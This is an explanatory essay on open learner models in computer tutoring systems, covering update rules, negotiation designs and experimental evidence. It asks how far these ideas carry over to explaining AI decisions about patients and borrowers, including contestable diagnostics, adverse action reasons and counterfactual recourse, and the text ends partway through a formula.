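# Open learner models as a guide to explaining AI decisions in medicine and credit

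## Open learner models and the question of transfer

An open learner model shows students or their teachers the estimates that a computer tutoring system keeps about a student. Researchers have been trying since the early 1970s to build tutoring systems that adapt to each student roughly as a private tutor does. Such a system needs a running record of what the student knows, misunderstands or can do, called the learner model (or, in many papers, the "student model"). At first most systems used this record to pick the next exercise but didn't show it to the student. Kay, Bartimote and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing learning by Open Learner Model (OLM) driven data design*, credit the researcher John Self, writing in 1990, with the broad idea of showing students the model. By 1994 one tutoring system had "skill meters", which showed students a changing score on each of a small set of skills.

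Researchers often call the contents of a learner model the machine's "beliefs" about the learner. The word is a metaphor for stored numbers and labels, and the numbers can be wrong.

Hospitals and lenders also run software that stores estimates about people and acts on those estimates, usually without showing people much of them. In 2018 three researchers in educational computing suggested that work on open learner models could help explain AI systems in other settings where mistakes have serious consequences. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what these models contain, what students can do with them, and how a student's position differs from a patient's or a borrower's.

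### How a system updates its estimate

CALMsystem is a small and clear example. Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children’s Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tried it with ten- and eleven-year-olds in the UK on six science topics. For each topic the system stores a score between 0 and 1. Once it has enough answers to go on, it recalculates the score after every multiple-choice question by this rule:

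new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × result

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one answer can move the score. Children see the score only as a smiley face and one of four labels: "low" up to 0.25, "moderate" up to 0.5, "good" up to 0.75 and "high" above that.

Suppose α = 0.3 and a child's score for evaporation is 0.40, which the screen shows as "moderate". A wrong answer lowers the score to 0.7 × 0.40 + 0 = 0.28. A right answer then raises it to 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 = 0.496, which is still "moderate" but just below the cutoff for "good". Another right answer raises it to 0.7 × 0.496 + 0.3 = 0.647, and the label changes to "good".

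The value 0.3 is illustrative but realistic. Kerly and Bull print a sample exchange in which two right answers move a child from "low" to "good", which the rule allows only if α lies between about 0.18 and 0.5. With α = 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same three answers would have ended at 0.482, and the label would have stayed at "moderate". Whoever sets α therefore influences what the child reads about their own ability, even when the answers and marks are the same.

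CALMsystem also keeps a score for the child's own confidence in each topic and smooths it with the same rule. Keeping the two scores separate lets the child compare them and lets the program point out where they differ. Other tutors use more complex methods. A common one, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, treats each step of a student's solution as evidence and computes the probability that the student has mastered the skill behind it. The display can look much the same, with a row of bars that grow and shrink.

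### What the student can do about it

Designers of open learner models have given students four degrees of control.

- An *inspectable* model is one the student can view but not change, except by carrying on with the exercises.
- A *persuadable* model lets the student challenge an estimate. The system then sets a short test, and changes the estimate if the student passes.
- In a *negotiated* model the student and the system have the same moves open to them. Either can challenge an estimate, offer evidence, ask for an explanation or suggest a compromise, and the aim is an estimate that both accept.
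- An *editable* model lets the student overwrite the estimate, and the system takes the new value without dispute.

In practice, negotiated and persuadable models overlap. The negotiated version of CALMsystem adds a chatbot. In the sample exchange, a child has claimed moderate confidence about evaporation, and the chatbot tells them that the system rates their knowledge as low. The child asks why and learns that they got three of four questions wrong. They ask for more questions and get two right. The system's rating rises to "good", and the child raises their own confidence to match. The child and the chatbot do discuss the rating, but it changed because of a test, as in a persuadable model. An earlier negotiated system, a language tutor named Mr Collins, handled unresolved disagreements more evenly by keeping both the student's view and its own.

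Giving students more control over a learner model is not obviously better. In 2006 Mabbott and Bull gave students tools to edit their learner models, persuade the system to change them, and negotiate changes with it (*Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*). The students did not simply favour the most powerful tool.

Susan Bull and Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, drew up a framework for describing all these designs in 2007 and revised it in 2016. They named it SMILI (Student Models that Invite the Learner In). A designer using it describes how the open model fits into the wider system, how it has been evaluated, what part of it is open, how the interface presents that part, and who controls access. The revision adds the intended reader, because school managers and policy-makers had become interested in data once meant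 for a student and a teacher.

The framework also lists six purposes for opening a model:

1. to make the model more accurate;
2. to help students plan, monitor and reflect on their learning;
3. to let students collaborate or compete;
4. to help them find their way through the material;
5. to respect their right to see and control data about themselves, and to earn their trust;
6. to assess them.

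How much of the model to show depends on the purpose. Bull and Kay thought students needed access to the complete model to exercise their right to data about themselves, but only a selection for reflection or navigation. The first and fifth purposes have clear counterparts in a hospital or a bank, where a record may be wrong and the person it concerns may have a right to see it. The second has a weaker counterpart in lending, where a refused borrower wants to know what to do next. Competition seems to have no counterpart in medicine, since patients have no obvious reason to compete over their risk scores. The revised framework adds three more purposes, and one of them, pooling data from several sources in one view, describes a credit file fairly well.

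The word "scrutable" is used in different senses in this literature. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018), the paper behind the proposal to carry these ideas beyond education, calls a model scrutable if users can view its current assessment of them, which Bull and others call inspectable. Kay means something more demanding. In an example from *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001), Jane wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper has picked a certain film story for her. She should be able to find the stored value for that interest and a record of what went into it, such as her past ratings and orders. Kay's case for opening such models was not confined to schools. The main reason is that people should feel in control of software that adapts to them, and Kay also cites the European data protection directive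 of 1995, which called for personal data in "intelligible form".

Kay's sense of "scrutable" also allows for incomplete understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022), which Kay and Conati co-wrote, explains that "scrutable", unlike "transparent", conveys that finding the answers takes real effort and that even then a person may understand only some aspects of a sophisticated system. The handbook chapter *Scrutable AIED* also describes scrutability in terms of the effort a learner must invest. A patient in pain or a family whose house purchase is falling through may have little energy for this. Below, "inspectable" describes a model that a person can view, and "scrutable" keeps Kay's meaning.

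### Kinds of system and kinds of explanation

Most open learner models of the first thirty years belonged to knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from rules or facts that experts have written down. CALMsystem is one of these. A person chose its update rule, and anyone can repeat its calculations by hand. A machine-learned model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from fitting it to past data. Conati and colleagues describe one in TARDIS, a job-interview trainer for young people at risk of long-term unemployment. The model predicts the quality of the trainee's behaviour from signals such as gaze, gesture and voice. Language models have since moved further from hand-written rules. *Explainable Few-Shot Knowledge Tracing* (Frontiers Journals, 2025) describes a method in which a general-purpose language model reads between 4 and 16 of a student's past answers,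 infers what the student has mastered, and describes the weaknesses in ordinary prose. The student gets a fluent explanation but has no short rule to check it against.

Some machine-learned models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to follow directly. For the rest, researchers have developed methods that explain an output after the model has produced it. Two of these methods matter for medicine and credit, and the CALMsystem sum can illustrate both.

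A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. The child's final score of 0.647 consists of 0.300 from the latest right answer, 0.210 from the right answer before it, nothing from the wrong answer, and 0.137 left over from the starting score. The shares add up exactly because the rule is a weighted sum. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs has no such natural division, so the attribution method has to impose one.

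A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have produced a different decision. If the child had also got the first of the three questions right, the score would have been 0.794 and the label "high". This explanation is of little use, since the child cannot go back and change that answer. Recourse is limited to changes that would reverse the decision and that the person can actually make. For this child, recourse takes only one more right answer, which would raise the score to 0.753, also labelled "high".

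Explanations can also be true and still leave out what decided the outcome. The chatbot tells a child that they got three of four questions wrong, but the rule also depends on the order of the answers. Starting again from 0.40 with α = 0.3, one right answer followed by three wrong ones gives 0.199, or "low", while three wrong answers followed by a right one give 0.396, or "moderate". An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the system computed. If an explanation of a one-line rule can omit something this important, there is reason to check for similar omissions in explanations of larger models.

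### Students, patients and borrowers

A clinical decision support tool is software that uses data about a patient to help a clinician make decisions. Its output may be a warning that two drugs interact, which experts can write as a rule, or an estimate of the chance that the patient will develop sepsis, which more often comes from a machine-learned model. A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay, based mainly on the borrower's record with earlier debts. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what price.

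Like a learner model, AI systems in medicine and credit turn a person's history into an estimate that someone acts on, but the people involved have different roles. Below, "the person described" means the student, patient or borrower whom the estimate is about, and "the operator" means the school, hospital, insurer or lender that runs the system and acts on its output.

| | Tutoring system | Clinical decision support | Credit score |
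|---|---|---|---|
| Who is described | The student | The patient | The borrower |
| Who reads the output | The tutoring program and the teacher; also the student, if the model is open | Usually the clinician | The lender's staff or the lender's software |
| Who decides | The program picks the next task; a teacher or student can often overrule it | The clinician, with the patient's consent | The lender |
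| Who bears an error | The student, in lost time or a wrong picture of their own ability | The patient, in health; the clinician and hospital may have to answer for it | A sound borrower wrongly refused loses the loan and the lender loses business; a bad loan hurts both |

In tutoring, the student the model describes can also read it and act on it within a minute. Everyone involved wants roughly the same thing, an accurate estimate and a student who improves. In a hospital, the first reader is a trained clinician with little time, and an explanation that suits the clinician may mean nothing to the patient. In lending, the reader is the lender, and the person described is the borrower on the other side of the transaction. Borrowers want a high score whether or not it is accurate, so if they could edit their scores, the scores would soon be useless to the lender.

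New evidence is also easier to get in some fields than in others. A child who disputes a rating can answer two more questions on the spot. A patient can sometimes repeat a blood test, while a borrower who wants to show reliability may need months of punctual payments. The persuadable model, perhaps the most natural candidate for use in other fields, works in tutoring partly because a fair test is always available.

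### What the 2018 paper proposed

Cristina Conati (University of British Columbia), Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta and Manolis Mavrikis (both University College London) presented the proposal in a short position paper at a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning in Stockholm. Their central claim is that research on tutoring systems and open learner models "can provide a valuable starting point for a framework of interpretable AI". They therefore consider this research relevant to both knowledge-based and machine-learned systems in other high-stakes contexts.

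This is a modest claim, and the body of the paper narrows it. In one place Conati and colleagues refer to contexts that involve modelling human behaviour and decision-making. That includes credit scoring, since repayment is behaviour, but not a tool that reads scans for tumours. In another they refer to contexts that require interpretability, explainability and user control. But whether patients or borrowers should have control over the model is disputed, and Conati and colleagues don't argue for it there. The paper does not mention medicine or lending by name.

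The paper gives two reasons why a tutoring system should be able to explain itself. First, the explanation is often part of the lesson, since a student who learns why an answer was wrong has learned some algebra. Second, explanations build trust, which makes students willing to follow the system's suggestions and teachers willing to adopt it. Only the second reason applies directly to medicine and credit. A bank does not refuse a loan to teach the applicant about credit, even if the applicant learns something from the refusal. Trust is also worth having only where the system deserves it, and an explanation alone cannot establish that.

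Conati and colleagues call the findings on open student models "initial", and say that researchers in their field have yet to study systematically to whom, when and to what extent explanations help. They report no test outside education. They also acknowledge that the vast majority of open learner models had been knowledge-based, so even within teaching, the extension to machine learning was largely a hope. They add that the more a user can do with a model, the more interpretable its inner workings may need to be. A bar chart can summarise almost any model, but a system that has to justify an estimate in discussion with a user needs a detailed record of how it reached that estimate.

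The proposal to apply open learner models elsewhere mainly offers a set of design questions, taken from Bull and Kay: why open the model, which aspects to show, how users reach it and how much they can change it, and who has access. These questions also make sense for a sepsis alert or a credit score, which counts in the proposal's favour, but the answers found in education may not apply there. Four years after the proposal, Khosravi and colleagues wrote that explanation in education shares much with other uses of AI, including the need to account for accuracy, fairness and privacy, but also has distinctive needs, such as giving learners responsibility for their own learning. Because Conati co-wrote that paper, it reads as a friendly qualification of the earlier claim. It leaves open which findings apply both in education and elsewhere.

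### Three positions

People who agree that patients and borrowers deserve protection from bad estimates disagree about how to protect them. The first position, and the closest to open learner models, is that patients and borrowers should be able to see what the system has stored about them, ask how it got there, and dispute it. Its supporters emphasize contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered.

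The second position is that an explanation should give reasons and recourse, meaning a route to a better outcome. On this view, a refused borrower has little use for a detailed account of the lender's model, but needs to know what counted against them and what they could change. The main tools for this are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. US law already requires something like the reasons part in the adverse action notice, the statement of main reasons that a lender must send when it refuses credit. A later section covers how lenders compute those reasons.

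The third position is to rely on tested performance. Its supporters point out that medicine has long relied on trials to justify using drugs whose workings nobody fully understood. They would trust a tool's record over any explanation if the tool has proved accurate on patients or borrowers like those it will be used on, and if someone keeps checking its accuracy. They also worry that a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a poor tool.

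## The case for opening the model to the person it describes

Some errors in a stored estimate are visible only to the person it describes. In 2007 Zapata-Rivera and colleagues built EI-OSM, a system that lets students, teachers and parents add evidence to a student's record. One of their examples is a visually impaired student who took a test in the standard font size. The low score is a correct record of the test but poor evidence of what the student knows. The student could easily report this problem, which a better formula for combining scores would not reveal.

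The same can happen in a clinic. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) describes a patient who hears that a test result matters for a system's diagnosis of them but knows they never had the test.

There are reasons besides accuracy to open a model. Kerly and Bull argue that students who have to defend their own view against the system's think harder about what they know, and can then plan their studies better. Others hold that people have a claim to data about themselves even if they learn nothing from it. In the lecture slides *Open Learner Models*, Bull credits John Self with the idea, from 1988, that students have a right to access their own data. Kay makes the related argument that people should feel in control of software that adapts to them.

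Bull and Kay's point that the purpose decides how much to show also applies to how much control the person gets. If the purpose is to make the model more accurate, a read-only screen is not enough, because the person's evidence has to feed into the estimate. Experiments can count against the arguments from accuracy and learning by showing that open models become no more accurate or that people learn nothing from them, but such results cannot show that a patient has no claim to see the record.

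In their 2018 proposal, Conati and colleagues argue that tutoring is already a high-stakes use of AI, because a system's decisions may have lasting effects on a student's learning and development. They add that tutoring now has the same technical problem as other fields, because designers are turning to machine learning for activities such as exploring a simulation, where experts find it hard to describe good performance. If experiments show that open models have worked in these conditions, designers in other fields have a reason to start from them.

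### How a negotiation runs

Negotiation lets the person add evidence to the model without the system simply taking their word for it. The system Mabbott and Bull tried in 2006 taught C programming and worked roughly as follows, though the programming mistake described here is invented.

1. *Claim.* The screen shows that the student probably misunderstands how C compares two values. The student registers disagreement and proposes a better rating.
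2. *Evidence.* The program explains its rating by showing earlier answers. In two of them the student typed one equals sign, which stores a value, where C needs two to compare values.
3. *Challenge.* The student looks at the answers and still disagrees, because both were typing errors.
4. *New test.* The program sets a short series of questions aimed at this one misunderstanding.
5. *Revision.* If the student answers them correctly, the program changes the rating. If not, the rating stands, and the student has seen fresh evidence for it.

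The second step requires more stored data than the estimate does. CALMsystem, the children's science program, can update a score using only the old score and the latest answer. But its chatbot could not tell a child that they got three of four questions wrong unless the program also kept a record of the answers. An operator that keeps only the final score cannot show the evidence behind it to someone who asks.

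People can also object to different parts of an assessment. In xOLM, a mathematics system from 2007, Van Labeke and colleagues let students object to a piece of evidence (they misunderstood the exercise), to the assumptions behind it (the exercise was harder than the program assumed) or to the way the program combined the evidence. A patient could likewise object that a blood pressure reading belongs to someone else, that it was taken just after they climbed the stairs, or that it counts for too much against years of normal readings.

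Designers also differ on what should happen when the student and the system still disagree. Mr Collins, the language tutor, stores both views. In xOLM, the student's challenge succeeds. EER-Tutor, which teaches database design, changes its rating only in response to the student's answers to extra questions. EI-OSM leaves the decision to the teacher. A hospital could most easily adopt EI-OSM's rule, with a clinician in the teacher's place. A lender could hardly adopt xOLM's rule, since every refused applicant would have a reason to keep objecting.

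### What a skill bar stands for

In the algebra tutor that Long and Aleven studied, each skill has a bar, and Bayesian Knowledge Tracing sets its length. Besides the stored probability that the student has learned the skill, the method uses three fixed numbers:

- *slip*, the chance that a student who has the skill gets a step wrong anyway;
- *guess*, the chance that a student who lacks the skill gets the step right;
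- *learning*, the chance that a student who lacked the skill picks it up while working on the step.

Suppose the stored probability is 0.40, slip is 0.10 and guess is 0.20, and the student gets a step right. There are two ways this could have happened. The student had the skill and did not slip, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Or the student lacked the skill and guessed, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The first explanation accounts for 0.36 out of a total of 0.48, so the new estimate is

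0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The program then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill. With a learning value of 0.15, the estimate becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875, and the bar grows from 0.40 to about 0.79. After a wrong answer, the same steps would have lowered the estimate to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, then raised it to about 0.22.

The program has to use an average guess rate, but the student also knows whether this answer was a guess. In this model only a student who lacks the skill guesses, so an honest "I guessed" should lower the estimate to zero before the program adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill. The bar would then show 0.15 instead of 0.79. Similarly, a student who gets a step wrong may know that it was a slip. But a student who just wants a higher bar can also call a mistake a slip, so negotiation includes a new test.

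A bar that shows 0.79 without the guess rate or the answers behind it gives the student no way to raise any of this. Long and Aleven's tutor instead used its bars to teach self-assessment. Students first rated their own skills, then asked to see the program's rating and watched the bars move to their new positions.

### What the experiments measured

Kerly and Bull's CALMsystem study directly compared viewing a model with negotiating it. They used a diagnostic test to divide 25 children into two groups of similar mixed ability. One group could view their models, and the other could also discuss them with the chatbot. The reported averages imply 12 viewers and 13 negotiators. Each child used the system for two hours in total, split between two sessions three weeks apart.

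Kerly and Bull measured each child's error in self-assessment by adding up the gaps between the child's confidence and the system's score across the six topics. This error averaged 1.74 at the start, or 0.29 per topic, which is a little more than the width of one of the four labels. Negotiation reduced it by 1.35 on average and viewing alone by 0.45. Every negotiator ended closer to the system's scores, while at least one viewer moved further away. Negotiators answered about 35 questions each and viewers about 51, so more practice does not explain the result. Kerly and Bull acknowledge that the novelty of a chatbot might explain part of it.

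A bigger problem is that this measure treats agreement with the system as accuracy. Suppose a child knows a topic well but the questions are badly worded. The system's score is 0.30, the child's confidence is 0.70, and the gap is 0.40. If the chatbot persuades the child to lower their confidence to 0.30, the gap disappears and the study records an improvement, although the child now judges their own knowledge less accurately. This is a real risk because the chatbot raised disagreements itself, and the first option it offered was for the child to adopt the system's view. Kerly and Bull call their measure a proxy. They point out that smoothing and broad labels reduce the effect of accidental mistakes, but these methods would not correct for bad questions. In a hospital, the same measure would record an improvement when a patient came to accept a wrong diagnosis.

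Researchers can get around this problem by planting errors in the model and seeing whether people correct them. Bull and colleagues did this in 2008 with a model that students could edit, and their results suggest that students' changes can make a model more accurate. This design comes closer to testing what a hospital or lender would want to know.

Other researchers measured learning, which does not depend on agreement with the model. Long and Aleven ran two classroom experiments with 302 seventh and eighth graders in total, by far the largest samples among these studies. In the smaller experiment, students who saw the skill bars and rated themselves learned more about solving equations. In the larger one, the open model helped only when students also shared in choosing the next problem. That result fits the idea that an estimate is most useful to people who have a decision to base on it.

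Mitrovic and Martin (2007), in *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment*, studied skill meters in two software tutors for university students. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, showed the meters on request or when the student was choosing a problem. KERMIT, which teaches database design, showed them all the time. Self-assessment improved at least among the weaker students. In an earlier experiment with SQL-Tutor, seeing the model made no significant difference to final test scores overall, but less able students who saw their models scored significantly higher than those who did not. Such a subgroup gain is weaker evidence than an overall gain because it can easily arise by chance.

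Somyürek and Brusilovsky (2015), in *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance*, followed graduate students through eleven weeks of a database course. The students' regular self-assessment improved both with an ordinary open model and with a version that added a social comparison. Duan, Mitrovic and Churcher (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Multiple Open Student Models in EER-Tutor*, also report a positive effect on learning. But their control group already had skill meters, and the other group had additional displays such as a concept map, so the study is better evidence about which displays to use than about whether to open the model at all.

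Most of these systems follow rules that a person can read, so TARDIS, the job-interview trainer, is a better guide to machine-learned models. In its controlled study, 14 young people aged 16 to 18 saw the system's assessment of their interview behaviour and 14 did not. Those who saw it improved significantly in key behaviours. Youth workers could also use the displays in follow-up sessions with the trainees, so it is hard to separate the effect of the display from the effect of their help.

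*Open learner models and learning analytics dashboards* (2018), a systematic review, covers 102 articles that introduced 107 open learner models. The articles reported evaluations of 80 models (75 per cent), but this count includes usability tests and opinion surveys as well as controlled trials. Only 42 models (39 per cent) were evaluated in a real class. Also 42 models let the learner contribute any information to the model. Tests of negotiation are rarer and smaller still. The published trial of Mr Collins had nine participants, and that of STyLE-OLM, a later system of the same kind, had seven.

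### Explanations raise trust more easily than learning

*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) describes a tutor that goes further than showing students an estimate. It teaches a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which require finding values that meet a set of conditions. Machine learning sorted 110 earlier students into those who learned more and those who learned less, and extracted rules that describe how each group used the program. When a new student behaves like the group that learned less, the tutor offers a hint, such as to use the reset button less.

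In one version, students could ask why they had received a hint, and one page of the explanation showed the calculation. In the published example, the rules that matched the student's behaviour had a combined weight of 432 out of a possible 1,383, which gave a "lower learning" score of 0.313. A machine-learned model made of weighted rules can therefore be as easy to check as CALMsystem's formula. The designers did not try to explain how the program had found the rules.

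The researchers recruited 72 people, but 25 did so well that they never received a hint. The researchers mainly compared 24 students who had opened the explanations with 17 who had none. Students who had seen explanations trusted the hints more, rated them as more helpful and were more willing to have them again. They did not learn significantly more. Between the first and last tests, they made on average 49 per cent of the improvement possible for them, against 45 per cent for the others (p = 0.7).

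The figures on trust also need caution, because the researchers left out six students who had access to explanations but never opened them. Some of these students had found the hints useless or had not wanted any, so leaving them out may have made the explanations look better for trust than they were. Explanations also seemed to help less conscientious students learn and to hinder more conscientious ones, and they made the hints more confusing for weaker readers. With so few students, these differences are only leads for further research. Still, a rise in trust without a rise in learning is also what one would expect if explanations mainly reassured people.

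Younger students can completely misread a display. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) describes how explanations for a platform that recommends exercises were developed over four small studies with pupils, teachers and other education specialists in Belgium. One diagram showed why the program had picked certain exercises by plotting them close to the pupil's current level. All six pupils in the second study found the dots unclear, at least at first, and one wrongly thought that the dots were other pupils and that the program was comparing them. A second diagram, which showed how far the pupil's level would rise if they got the exercises right, was better received, and two of the six called it motivating. Teachers got more from the first diagram than pupils did.

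### How much control people should have

Results from education count against letting people overwrite a model's estimate of them, even though this would be the simplest design if they knew best. In Mabbott and Bull's study, in which students could see their model in seven formats, the editable version was the least popular. Conati and colleagues report, from evidence they describe as anecdotal, that students did not trust their own judgement and expected help from the system, and that novices in particular trusted the system less when they could edit the model. They also cite later work by Basu and colleagues in which students had great freedom to build and change models, received detailed help when they got stuck, and learned significantly more. However, building a model as a learning exercise is very different from correcting an official record.

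Students also tend to adjust their scores upwards. In 2004 Zapata-Rivera and Greer tried VisMod with 110 children aged ten to twelve. The system displayed a child's knowledge of cell biology as a diagram, with one node for the child's view, one for the system's and a third combining the two. The children worked in six arrangements, including alone, in pairs, with an on-screen guide and with a teacher. Overall, they were more inclined to raise their recorded level of knowledge than to lower it. They did so with little to gain, while a higher score might get a borrower a mortgage.

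Both findings are about estimates, and people are better judges of facts about themselves. A patient is usually surer of having had a kidney removed than a student is of having mastered fractions. People are often the best source on what happened to them, but they are much less reliable on what it implies about their chance of falling ill or repaying a loan. It would be sensible to let people correct facts when they have good evidence, and to change the estimate only through recalculation or a new test. Persuadable and negotiated models already work roughly like this.

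### Tutors built on language models

A language model can tutor a student without keeping a learner model. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that schools should not treat language models as a replacement for learner models. They had different programs predict whether a student's next answer would be right, using logs of school mathematics exercises from the ASSISTments platform. They scored each program by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A neural network designed to track students' knowledge scored 0.83. The language model scored 0.69, and 0.77 after further training on the same kind of data. It also often moved its skill estimates the wrong way, for example by lowering one after a correct answer.

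The language model was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The more lasting problem is that nobody can inspect or dispute an estimate that the program never stores. If a student asks such a tutor to assess their algebra, it can produce a sensible answer on the spot, but that assessment may not be what determined the last exercise. Designers can avoid this by having the tutor save its estimates and use them to choose what to teach. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend something similar, combining language models with an explicit learner model.

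The neural network that did best has a milder form of the same problem. It produces a probability for every skill, which a designer can show as bars. But its parameters are the weights of a network with 128 hidden units, and none of them is a slip or guess rate that a student could question.

### Contestable diagnostics

In medicine, the proposal most similar to the negotiated learner model comes from Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*. They start from European data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and argue that being allowed to disagree is worth little to a patient who lacks information about how the diagnosis was made. They therefore define a sufficient explanation as one that lets a patient challenge the diagnosis effectively, and derive thirteen items of information from four things a patient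 might want to contest.

| What the patient may contest | What is at stake | What the hospital must be able to tell the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Privacy, and harm from wrong or outdated data | Which types of data the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | Discrimination | What data the system learned from, who labelled the data, and what tests for bias it has had |
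| Performance | Harm from a wrong diagnosis | How accurate the system is and how testers established this; the main indicators behind this diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a reconsideration |
| Division of work | Harm from a badly organised process, such as staff relying too much on the system | What the system did, what the staff did, and who is responsible |

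Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, patients would always be told that an AI system had contributed advice, but would get the rest of the information only if they wanted to contest the result. Nobody would need to be able to follow the system's calculations from start to finish, so hospitals could keep using neural networks. Ploug and Holm conclude that contestability requires money and staff training but does not reduce accuracy. Some object that doctors cannot fully explain their own reasoning either. Ploug and Holm reply that doctors should have to meet similar requirements, adapted to them because asking for a doctor's training data makes no sense.

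One of the thirteen items, the main indicators behind a particular patient's diagnosis, is harder for a hospital to supply than the proposal suggests. In their later paper, Ploug and Holm write that current explanation methods simplify what a system does and mostly describe which inputs matter to it in general. The second point is somewhat too pessimistic, since LIME, which they call probably the most used method, explains a specific output. But LIME does this by fitting a simpler model, and the clinician then simplifies the result again for the patient. If the original model is complex, the patient may end up contesting an approximation of how it reached the diagnosis.

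The later paper also considers what patients are likely to ask. Some want to know how certain the diagnosis is. Others expected a different diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms received it, and want to know why they did not. Others suspect a problem with the process, such as a developer with a commercial interest. A list of influential inputs answers few of these questions. Ploug and Holm conclude that staff should first find out what puzzles the patient. A student using CALMsystem negotiates with the program, whereas Ploug and Holm's patient negotiates with a clinician, who may also have to explain why they followed the system's advice.

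In lecture slides, Holm (2024) adds that patients need a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse the involvement of AI. A second opinion serves the same purpose as the new test in tutoring. It provides fresh evidence, and the patient can get it without proving the first diagnosis wrong.

Ploug and Holm wrote their requirements for medicine, where decisions are supposed to serve the patient. They suggest that credit decisions, which also have to serve the company, should meet at least these requirements and could reasonably be held to stronger ones. This conflict of interest gives borrowers more reason to want information and a way to challenge the decision.

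### What a hospital or lender would have to do

Few supporters of open models would ask a hospital or lender to publish its code or let people write their own scores. Taken together, the proposals from education and medicine ask it to:

- tell people that a system has produced an estimate about them, and what part the system and the staff each played in the decision;
- show them the estimate and the data behind it, with the source of each item, in terms they can understand;
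- name the inputs that mattered most in their case, and say how accurate the system has proved in tests and on whom;
- accept evidence from them, and keep their view on record beside the system's if the disagreement remains;
- offer a new test or a second opinion where possible, and otherwise say what evidence would lead to a reconsideration;
- give them the name of someone who has the authority to change the decision.

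## The case for giving reasons and a route to a different outcome

Supporters of reasons and recourse think a lender owes a refused borrower an explanation of why it refused and what would change its decision, but can keep the rest of the model private.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this view its best-known defence in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argue that an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. That statement can be true of a one-line rule or a network with ten million parameters, and the applicant needs no training to use it. The lender keeps its trade secrets and gives less help to people trying to game the system than if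 it disclosed that logic. Wachter and colleagues want operators to give these statements after every automated decision, favourable or not.

Why a lender refused a loan and what would change the decision are separate questions that can have different answers. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on recourse, gives the example of Mario, a homeowner who asks both after a lender turns down his application for a renovation loan. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) distinguish between justification and guidance. The "principal reasons" that US lenders must give are a justification. People deserve to know what mattered most in the decision, even if they can do nothing about it. A counterfactual explanation is guidance towards a different decision, and it may leave out whatever counted most against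 the applicant.

### One application on a scorecard

A scorecard is a simple credit model that awards points for each input and adds them up. In an invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores at least 280 of a possible 390 points. One applicant has a three-year-old credit file, owes $8,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, has never missed a payment and has a middling income.

| Input | Points | Maximum | Points lost | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall against that average |
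|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of credit file | 40 | 90 | 50 | 75 | 35 |
| Use of credit limits | 30 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Payment record | 120 | 120 | 0 | 105 | none |
| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 | 55 | none |
| Total | 250 | 390 | 140 | 285 | 35 |

The simplest way to choose the reasons is to rank the inputs by points lost. The notice would then list use of credit limits, age of credit file and income, in that order. Credit-score companies rank their "reason codes", the short standard phrases that come with a score, in much the same way. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* explains that the most influential factor comes first, and that people with very high scores get codes too, generally because they fall just short of the maximum on some input. A code therefore shows where an applicant fell short of a perfect score, which may have little to do with why they were refused.

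*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), suggests instead comparing the applicant with people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. With the averages in the table, this changes the reasons in the letter, although the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same. The age of the file now comes first and use of credit limits second. Income drops off the list because this applicant earns more points for it than people who just passed.

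The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, and says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough without "too short". A lawful letter could therefore read "age of credit file, use of credit limits" and leave the applicant to guess what to do about either.

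Recourse starts instead from the 30 points the applicant is missing. Suppose this lender awards 30 points to people who use more than 75 per cent of their credit limits, 50 points for more than 50 and up to 75 per cent, 70 points for more than 30 and up to 50 per cent, and 100 points for 30 per cent or less. The applicant now uses 80 per cent. Paying off $3,000 would lower this to 50 per cent and add 40 points, and the lender would approve the application at 290. Paying off $2,000 would add only 20 points, and the lender would refuse again at 270.

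A higher income alone cannot reverse the decision, because even the maximum points for income would bring the total to only 270. If a seven-year-old credit file earns 70 points, waiting four years for the file to reach that age could reverse the decision by bringing the total to exactly 280, but the applicant cannot shorten the wait.

### The smallest change that works

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by searching for a set of inputs that is close to the person's own but gets the desired score. In symbols, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

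λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

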